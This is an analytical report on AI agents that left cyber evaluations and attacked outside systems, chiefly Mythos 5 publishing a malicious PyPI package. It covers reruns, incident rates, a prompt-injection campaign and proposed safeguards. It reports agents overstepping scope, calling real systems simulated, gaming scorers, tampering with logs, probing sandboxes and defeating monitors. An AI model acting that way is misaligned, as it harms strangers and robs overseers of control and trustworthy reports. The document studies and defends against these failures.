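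A blunter message did change Mythos 5's behaviour. In reruns, Anthropic added one line to a tool's output, saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then abandoned its original route to uploading the package in every rerun, and in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

A model that was completely indifferent to harming strangers would have ignored this line. Looking for a simulated registry could be the right response if the model can tell it from a real one, which Mythos 5 had just failed to do. But it stopped only when it was certain, and real servers don't normally carry a notice saying they are real.

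### Why a reminder wore off

In another set of reruns, Anthropic added a user message reminding the model to touch only the systems named in the task. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. With one turn between the reminder and the harmful action, the figure fell to 55 per cent, then to 45 per cent with two turns and 40 per cent with three.

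Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues with a plan mainly because it has already started. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. Momentum could also help explain why none of AISI's 16 clarifications stopped the attack on myNetwork in any replay. By then, the agent had prepared its malicious change and was about to submit it, whereas Mythos 5 at action 67 had not yet opened a PyPI account.

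The drop from 90 to 40 per cent may exaggerate how quickly an instruction loses its effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original session, Mythos 5 was given a record in which it seemed to have already ignored the reminder. If it had received the reminder during that session, it would usually have stopped at once, and those later turns wouldn't exist. The test also can't show how well a scope statement in the original prompt would have worked, because every rerun began with an attack already under way.

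Even with the added evidence, the reruns can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the responses that websites and servers would have sent. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Looking for hidden doubts

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes the activations in English. Another, the template lens, measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. If the activations resembled those that usually precede "probably" while the model was confidently calling the internet simulated, the model might have had doubts that it didn't write down.

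The results slightly support this. In sentences that called the environment simulated, signals for words of uncertainty appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences. The autoencoder also described the environment as real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, while the autoencoder described a real Stripe page.

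It was a real Stripe page, so the description may reflect the page's appearance rather than the model's beliefs about it. The autoencoder can also make things up. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm, it consistently described the model as rationalising, with phrases like "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing such a justification, so the autoencoder may only have been summarising the text.

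Anthropic ran a better check on its internal research model. Among 210 answers in which that model said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway, the tool consistently found rationalisation in 10. It found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers in which the model stopped. Even this comparison is weak, because an answer in which the model stops is unlikely to include an argument for continuing. Anthropic regards the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own, and they add little to the evidence from the reruns.

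### Models that were wrong in other ways

Claude Opus 4.7 did not think its target was simulated. About 1,800 actions into its exercise, it found a real company with nearly the same name, and it described the people in the company's database as real users. When Anthropic asked later, the model answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time, and that it had permission to enter the system 75 per cent of the time.

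Companies sometimes let outsiders attack their live systems, but Opus 4.7's only evidence of such an arrangement was the similar name and a working connection. On average, it estimated a 25 per cent chance that it was attacking an unrelated real company. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, but when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it always answered that nobody had.

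A domain record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 engaged with the site in about 67 per cent of reruns with the record, compared with 69 per cent without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 needed to know what it was allowed to do, so telling it that the internet was real would probably not have prevented this attack, though a similar statement did stop Mythos 5's upload.

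The internal research model at least investigated whether the internet was real. After its target shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the question and ran tests. The certificates it found were genuine, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and replies seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, and reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of reruns.

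The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped, which Anthropic cited in July as a sign that newer models might behave better. The reruns suggest this was mostly luck, because the model stopped within 10 actions only 5.5 per cent of the time when restarted from the same moment. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model always stopped.

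### The case for blaming the setup

Anthropic's prompts described an environment without internet access, but that description doesn't forbid anything. A model that believes it has a reason to misinterpret every real website it finds, and if the model realizes the description is false, it still has no instruction to leave those websites alone. The Opus 4.7 reruns suggest that one clear prohibition could have prevented that model's attack.

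Some of the models also had no good way to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later gave the research model a working command for abandoning the task and promised not to penalise it for a justified exit. In reruns that started when the model found that its target was down, it always quit within four turns. This is strong evidence that the original exercise helped cause the break-in.

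Cyber evaluations are also unusually likely to produce this behaviour. They reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them thousands of times, so even a rare mistake is likely to happen eventually.

The setup is less convincing as a full explanation of AISI's case, because the open connection was deliberate and the faulty prompt affected only some of the agents that misbehaved. In August, AISI said that its analysis of what the agent believed gave "a mixed picture". In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed, but insisted that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

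In the accompanying study, Järviniemi and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A fair objection is that attacking a simulated character harms nobody, and a model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave better elsewhere. But Mythos 5 also called real people simulated, often for invalid reasons, so its claim that someone is simulated isn't enough to excuse bad behaviour.

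Other models also behaved differently when they continued from the same record. At action 67, Mythos 5 stopped in only about 23 per cent of Anthropic's single-turn reruns, while Claude Opus 5, a newer model, stopped every time. The harm required an open connection, but the choice of model affected whether the agent used it to publish malware.

### What training may have taught the models

Anthropic suspects that the incidents were partly due to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training by cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a flawed task can accidentally reward cheating. A model rewarded for getting around the rules of its training tasks may learn to get around rules in general.

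Anthropic had known for months that some of its training tasks were flawed. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions. It repaired these before using them again, but admits that some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

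To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. It then put this version and eight ordinary Claude models into a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The exercise had no honest solution. To get the flag, a model had to break into a simulated internal package service, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and use a stolen credential to read private data. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

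The version trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, and the ordinary models never did. Anthropic gives an uncertainty range of roughly 26 to 52 per cent, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If the ordinary models also had about 50 runs each, any one of them could still have a true attack rate of up to about 7 per cent, but the difference is much too large to be chance. Before the extra training, the same model didn't misbehave to the same degree in Anthropic's simulations, so the training very likely caused the change.

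This shows that reward hacking can make a model willing to attack outsiders, but not that it made Mythos 5 do so. Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked, although it had already published malware on the real PyPI. So the simulation must have missed something that mattered in the real incident, perhaps the long session or the conflicting evidence about whether the internet was real.

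Mythos 5's training records contain a closer match. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the environment was simulated. Most of these cases involved using websites and applications, sometimes in tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, Mythos 5 decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

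In training, Mythos 5 was right when it assumed it was in a sandbox. Anthropic thinks models may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. This would explain Mythos 5's behaviour on PyPI better than a general willingness to cheat would. However, in the group of tasks where Anthropic measured the habit, its rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.14 per cent over training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

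Anthropic may instead have failed to train the habit out. It had prepared some tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the one without, because staff found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

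A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it on a wider range of such tasks. In simulated tests, this version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both started from that checkpoint, so their later training probably explains most of the difference. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a lower score would have prevented the PyPI upload. Anthropic says it has found no single root cause.

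### Agents that tried to fool the scorer

METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents yet, but two of its staff and a contractor have investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt, the contractor, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

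Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Mistaking the real internet for a simulation doesn't explain why an agent would try to fool the scorer. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that considers what its grader will reward and adjusts its behaviour to match, and says that several companies' models have reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting. Reward-seeking fits the Hugging Face agents better than Mythos 5 on PyPI, which worked alone and was still trying to capture the flag when its session ended.

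## How often does this happen, in tests and outside them?

Claude models broke into outsiders' systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's tests, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The two rates can't be compared directly because the organisations counted different things, and neither rate measures how often agents publish malicious code.

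### One package in 141,006 runs

Anthropic counted every evaluation run in which a model could have obtained internet access. Probably only some of those runs had a live connection, and fewer gave the model a reason to use it, since a model that finds the flag inside the exercise can stop there. Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs with a live connection. If 1 per cent of the runs had one, or about 1,410, the models broke into somebody's system in 1 of every 235 of those runs.

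Four of the six runs were a single incident, in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because of one unlucky choice of name. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in a seventh run, but this rate excludes it because that run wasn't among the 141,006.

A model published a package in only one of the seven runs, Mythos 5's, and a single case allows only a very loose estimate of the rate. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 5.6 million to about 1 in 25,000.

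Dividing the seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search gives a rate of 1 in 69 million. This rate is even less informative, because only about 2 per cent of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access. The search is more useful as evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked a long series of similar cases. It found all four known incidents again, although a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. Anthropic says only that it found nothing else of similar or worse severity, so there may have been milder cases.

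A model's written reasoning can also make incidents harder to find. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitoring systems on the PyPI session, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. The wider search worked better than the monitor, since it did find this session.

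### Ten runs in 122

AISI reported that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. All of these agents had a live connection and a hard task, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's rate.

AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access. Anthropic's criterion would probably have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's run, for example. According to OpenAI (2026), the model reused a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server on its own machine to the internet, with exploit code for a program inside the range. The server didn't work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

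The Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol runs were neither independent nor matched, partly because agents shared accounts and notes. If they had been both, a gap this large in the same direction would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If four of the nine Mythos 5 agents that went out of bounds did so only because of what earlier agents had left behind, the rate for agents that did so on their own would be 5 in 43, or 12 per cent.

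The runs weren't matched because AISI used two ranges of different difficulty and gave some agents a faulty prompt. A model that got more of the hard or faulty runs would look worse than it is. To compare the models fairly, AISI would have needed to give each one the same mix of ranges and prompts, and to remove the shared accounts after each run.

According to the public descriptions, agents put harmful code on the public internet in at least three of the 122 runs, or about 2.5 per cent. One submitted the myNetwork pull request, another placed the scripts that Dependabot ran, and GPT-5.6 Sol set up its server. This is probably the most relevant rate from real events, but it applies to agents with hacking tools, a difficult target, an open connection and no cyber classifiers.

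Neither organisation's count covers the whole industry. OpenAI says one of its models broke into a real website during Irregular's tests, and the AI Incident Database lists a similar case involving Meta (*Incident 1633*). OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were, so its case can't be turned into a rate.

### What simulated tests can measure

Researchers can run a simulated test hundreds of times without endangering anyone. After the incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise with a realistic but fake internet. Models could solve it only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic ran the exercise 150 times with each of eight models and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

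In another set of tests, Anthropic gave the models software and data engineering tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
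| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than the other models in the hacking exercise, and with 150 runs per model, chance can't explain the difference. The two-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the company's chart.

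The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave in a different situation. Results also varied between replays of the real incidents. Opus 5 always stopped at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI upload, but it almost never stopped where Anthropic's internal research model had begun attacking other systems.

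The 82 per cent figure comes from a simulation run by an automated auditor, another AI model that actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic says this probably produced higher rates than a fixed environment would. The method is useful for finding out whether a model can be led into an attack, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that would happen in ordinary circumstances. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which Mythos 5 would attack strangers in real exercises.

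The overall rate also depends on how often agents get tasks like this one. If 1 in 10,000 tasks had an open connection and no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 did serious harm in 82 per cent of those, the overall rate would be about 1 in 12,000. Anthropic doesn't know how often these conditions occur in real use, so nobody can calculate the actual rate.

Another problem is that the test environment really was simulated. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only when their reasoning described the environment as fake. Because all three models were right that at least part of the environment was fake, the results may overstate the harm they would do on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 had also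 treated the real PyPI as simulated.

### Tests of newer models

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated AISI test that deals more directly with publishing malicious code. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent had failed at a hacking exercise and had internet access that seemed incidental. They ran each one five times, again with an AI auditor playing the websites and people. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the scenarios.

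These rates might have been higher with more time, because each run was limited to 200 turns and many ended while the agent was still trying to open an account. However, the scenarios were designed to produce this kind of attack, and the choice of scenario had a large effect. In the 10 scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs, or 52 per cent.

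Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to those 10 scenarios: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The original instructions had already listed the permitted networks, and the public internet wasn't among them. Even so, the rate of full attacks fell by more than four-fifths, to 8 per cent (4 of 49 runs), so the rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of the runs in this group, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No human was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the agent to continue using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. A person supervising the agent in ordinary use might have said no, so the rate could be lower there.

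GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes used its doubts to justify an attack. Some of its evidence was wrong. For example, it once called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint did have 64. The researchers can't say how much of the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra comes from the newer model noticing the simulation more often.

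In a later comparison that included Anthropic's models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. Some models that held back said an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. A model that stops because it can't get past a registration page may attack if registration is easier, so two models with the same low attack rate may not be equally safe. Opus 4.8 often reached the text limit before it finished, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

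### When a person wants the attack

In all of these tests, nobody told the agents to attack outsiders, but criminals can give an agent that task. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes how a GitHub account of that name attacked at least seven public projects between 21 February and 2 March 2026, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account opened pull requests containing malicious code, but it didn't need a maintainer to accept them. Some projects had set up GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs tests and other jobs, to run a stranger's code with the project's own permissions.

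Published counts of the successful attacks vary, partly because the sources use different standards of proof. Sharma gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6" in the same article, and InfoQ (2026) gives five out of seven. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, looks at six of the projects and considers the code's execution confirmed in only three. In the Microsoft and Datadog cases, Sharma points to automated jobs that paused for more than two minutes, which would fit malicious code running in the background. Cohen treats both cases as unconfirmed. The pauses are good evidence but not proof, so three is the safer count.

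The attack on Trivy, a widely used program that looks for security flaws in other software, did the most damage. The attacker stole a credential, took control of the project and deleted 97 releases. A malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors then appeared on a public marketplace. It contained instructions for five AI coding assistants to collect passwords and other data from programmers' machines. Robert estimates that users were exposed for about 34 hours, far longer than in the litellm or agent-framework hijacks.

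Another AI agent stopped one of the attacks. The attacker planted instructions in a project whose maintainers used Claude Code to review pull requests, hoping Claude Code would approve the change and alter the project's files. Claude Code recognised the attack in both attempts and warned the maintainers not to merge. The maintainers had also restricted what Claude Code could do, so the damage would have been limited even if the attack had worked.

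It is less clear how much of the campaign an agent carried out on its own. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". According to Pillar Security, it also automatically published a log of its results and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) and *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (Genkin, 2026) describe it as autonomous, while Cohen writes "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

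Cohen's wording seems wiser, because a human attacker could write the same profile and the claim about the model comes from the attacker. Sharma argues that a bot was scanning continuously, but Cohen counts about 37 hours of active operations over nine days, or roughly four hours a day, which one person could manage. The variety of methods and the automatic log suggest that an agent did much of the work. Someone still had to want the attacks, whether or not that person chose each target, so the campaign shows what an agent can do for an attacker and can't be counted as a case of an agent misbehaving on its own.

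Attackers also publish malicious tools for other people's agents to use. Many agents can load skills, which are small add-ons for particular jobs, and users share these in public collections. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. The number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

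About 0.3 per cent of the skills ESET examined were malicious. A fivefold rise in six months is alarming, but it may partly reflect growth in the collections or better detection by ESET. Classification is also difficult, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of two skill collections, warns that a "malicious" label can wrongly harm developers who make honest security-testing tools. Most importantly, ESET's figures count tools made for agents, but don't show how many of those tools agents wrote or published.

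### Ordinary use

By August, AISI had seen no clear sign of such activity outside tests. Anthropic also thinks it is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's agents on RubyGems are a counterexample because they were only collecting public documents, but a partial one because OpenAI was running them in its own tests.

At least one ordinary user has reported such a case. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. In one case, a coding agent called OpenClaw suggested creating "dummy test packages" on npm for educational purposes. It obtained the user's credentials and published malicious packages on the real registry. It carried on after the user told it to stop, and the user couldn't remove the packages because of account problems the agent had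 caused.

The evidence for this case is thin. Most reports in the study include a screenshot or transcript of the AI system's behaviour, but this one relies instead on what appears to be a genuine email exchange with an expert on open-source malware. It's also unclear how much the user had agreed to before the agent published anything. Still, the report dates from early March 2026, several months before the laboratories disclosed their incidents, so the user can't have been imitating them.

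Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 separate incidents in about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Most did not involve publishing code. They included agents that deleted files, ignored instructions to stop or lied about finished work. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts discussing such behaviour rose by only 70 per cent. This could mean that agents were misbehaving more often, that more people were using agents, or that users had become better at documenting problems.

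This study can't give an incident rate, which would be the share of agent sessions that contain an incident. Dividing 698 by 3.4 million gives the share of selected posts that describe a credible one. The study found only incidents that a user noticed, documented and posted on X in words that matched the researchers' search terms. An AI model also scored the posts, though it agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other. Some reports may be false or exaggerated, but real incidents that nobody posted could far outnumber them.

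An agent that publishes a malicious package could easily escape this kind of search. Its user may see only that the task is finished, and most users have nobody reading their agents' transcripts. The registry may remove the account and the file without learning that an AI model was responsible, as PyPI apparently did with Mythos 5's package. AI companies can also miss what their own agents do, even with full access to the records. According to a Washington Post story quoted by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had strayed from a cybersecurity test that spring.

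## What can laboratories and evaluators do to prevent publication?

Before the incidents, Anthropic relied mostly on one protection, the setup of the test environment. When the setup was wrong, nothing else kept Mythos 5 from reaching PyPI. Anthropic concluded in August that it had needed several protections, so that one could fail without putting strangers at risk.

Extra protections help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a check misses 1 open connection in 20, and a monitor misses 1 malicious upload in 20. If the failures are independent, both occur in only 1 case in 400. But a single misunderstanding can defeat two protections at once. Anthropic wrongly believed the exercise was offline, so it didn't notice the connection and included a false statement in the prompt. OpenAI similarly concludes from the Hugging Face intrusion that security controls must be "robust and independent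 of one another".

### Closing the connection and checking it

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only connection allowed is the one between the agent's software and the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators have to verify this setup before every evaluation.

The check for internet access needs to cover every machine in the exercise, because in the July incidents the internet connections were on machines that Claude reached during its task. It also needs to be automatic, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of testing with thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to inspect each one by hand. A short program could try to contact a public address from every machine and block the run if any attempt succeeded.

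A model may still find a flaw in the sandbox, so Anthropic recommends asking it to look for weaknesses beforehand, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to get out. This test has to happen offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model has to stop and report if it succeeds.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes large-scale tests in which agents playing attackers escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated from each other. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training, but the results show that an environment can have gaps even when it looks sealed to its designers.

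### Tasks that stay solvable

An agent that can't complete its task often looks for another way, so Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. But a check at the start would not have caught the problem in two of Anthropic's own four incidents, because the task became impossible partway through. In one, the internal research model's target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working. In the other, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target. The software running an evaluation should therefore keep checking that the target works and end the run if it doesn't.

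AISI's range, by contrast, had a solution, but some agents received the wrong prompt, which prohibited them from using it. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The checker needs to follow the same prompt as the agent. If the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise was to publish a package, a checker following the prompt would soon have had to ask which registry to use.

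A solvable task can still be too hard for a particular model. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company. Evaluators need hard tasks to find the limits of what a model can do, so they can't avoid this problem by using only easy ones.

### An instruction instead of a claim

In its new guidance, Anthropic also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access".

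The older wording makes a claim that can be false, as it was for Mythos 5. The newer wording gives the model a rule that applies whether or not the website is real. The rule does no harm in a closed sandbox, and it still prohibits the model from using a connection that somebody has left open.

A general ban on internet access may be too broad when the exercise includes a simulated internet, because a careful model might refuse to use a simulated PyPI that it needs to solve the exercise as intended. Anthropic therefore wants prompts to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. In an exercise about Brackwater Freight, the prompt could name the company's machines and the simulated registry, prohibit contact with anything else, and tell the agent to report any other connection it finds.

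The best evidence that clear scope statements help comes from AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, in which adding one sentence prevented most of the full attacks. But instructions aren't enough by themselves, since Anthropic's scope reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. Models can also find arguments for why a rule doesn't apply. Anthropic's September assessment gives this example from its stress tests: "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". An explicit ban on publishing would rule out that particular argument.

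### A way to give up

Anthropic reran its internal research model with the option to quit its task without penalty. When the reruns began at the point where the model found its target gone, it always quit within four turns. When they began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns only 40 per cent of the time. The option seems to work best before a model starts looking for reasons to continue.

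In other reruns, the research model had no exit, and Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never tried to attack the systems shown to be real, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Each new search gave it another chance to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

The command also has to work, and evaluators can easily test it before a run. When Opus 4.6 tried such a command, it failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software.

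A model that is allowed to exit a task might abandon one it could have solved, which would make it look less capable than it is. This is a realistic worry, since 18.6 per cent of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved a made-up excuse to give up. Evaluators can limit the problem by checking the model's stated reason for exiting and repeating the run if the task was working.

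An exit would probably have done less to prevent the PyPI upload. Mythos 5 wasn't stuck in the same way, because it had a plan it expected to work. In that situation, a person who can answer questions may be more useful. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission in AISI's simulations, and the software automatically told it to continue. Pausing the run until somebody replied would have been safer, though much slower.

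### Stopping a run while it happens

If an agent still tries to publish malicious code, a live monitor can block the upload. Anthropic has built one that examines each action before it runs. When a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Speed is especially important for published code, because removing a package doesn't help machines that have already run it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert was a false alarm before halting the process. Mythos 5's publishing stage took about 55 actions, or between 17 minutes and an hour, judging by the length of Anthropic's runs. Under the same rule, it might have finished before anyone stopped it.

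OpenAI's newer system is faster. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training work stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A monitor that ends runs must almost never flag a permitted action. Suppose it flags 1 in 1,000 by mistake, and that these mistakes are independent. A session of 1,882 actions, the length of Mythos 5's, would then finish without a false alarm only about 15 per cent of the time. With 1 mistake in 100,000 actions, that rises to about 98 per cent. Such accuracy is difficult to achieve in a hacking exercise, where most permitted actions look like attacks. Anthropic recommends giving the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can check whether the target is allowed rather than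 whether the action looks hostile.

### Tests of safeguards on the recorded incidents

Anthropic also tested the safeguards in its released products on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything harmful. They would probably have acted this early because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise.

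When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each session. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so evaluators who left the classifiers on couldn't run the exercise. This is strong protection for a public product, but many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, and the result doesn't show that the classifiers can tell a permitted attack from an attack on a third party.

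Claude Code's auto mode is less strict. It checks each proposed action that the user hasn't explicitly allowed. When it denies one, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user for a decision. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag task, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

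These percentages greatly affect how soon a person would hear about the problem. If denials were independent, three in a row would take an average of about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7, and 3,100 for the research model, which is more than twice the length of its session. Real denials probably cluster, so the user might hear much sooner.

In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was denied again. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5, but it didn't run enough tests to say how often the model would get round a block. An agent needs only one successful upload to publish malware, so a denial rate of 66 per cent wouldn't be reassuring if repeated denials didn't also interrupt the agent.

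Monitors that review transcripts afterwards can't prevent an upload, and the one Anthropic tested would probably have missed the PyPI case anyway.

### How much internet does a realistic test need?

The disagreement over internet access predates the incidents. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a paper from March 2025, points out that real attackers usually have full internet access, so a test without it may not represent a realistic risk. The paper also warns that tests can overstate risk. A developer may release a model with safeguards that are too weak if a test misses a dangerous ability, or restrict a useful model unnecessarily if the test exaggerates the danger.

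AISI and Irregular both defend internet access because it makes tests more realistic. The objection is that strangers bear the risk of a more accurate test without having agreed to it. Neither organisation says in its account how much lower models score offline, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy is gained by taking the extra risk.

Evaluators can often give agents the useful parts of internet access without the dangerous ones. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, which doesn't require permission to publish anything. An allowlist, which blocks every address that isn't on an approved list, could give them access to those tools. But an allowlist isn't enough by itself, because an agent that can freely reach GitHub to download tools can also open a pull request there. The controls also need to limit what the agent does on a permitted site, for example by allowing downloads and blocking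 uploads.

Evaluators can test publishing itself on a simulated registry. An agent attacking Brackwater could upload brackwater-tools to it, and the company's simulated laptops could install the package. The evaluators would learn whether the model can carry out the attack, and no outsider could receive the code. They would learn less about whether the model could get past PyPI's real registration checks.

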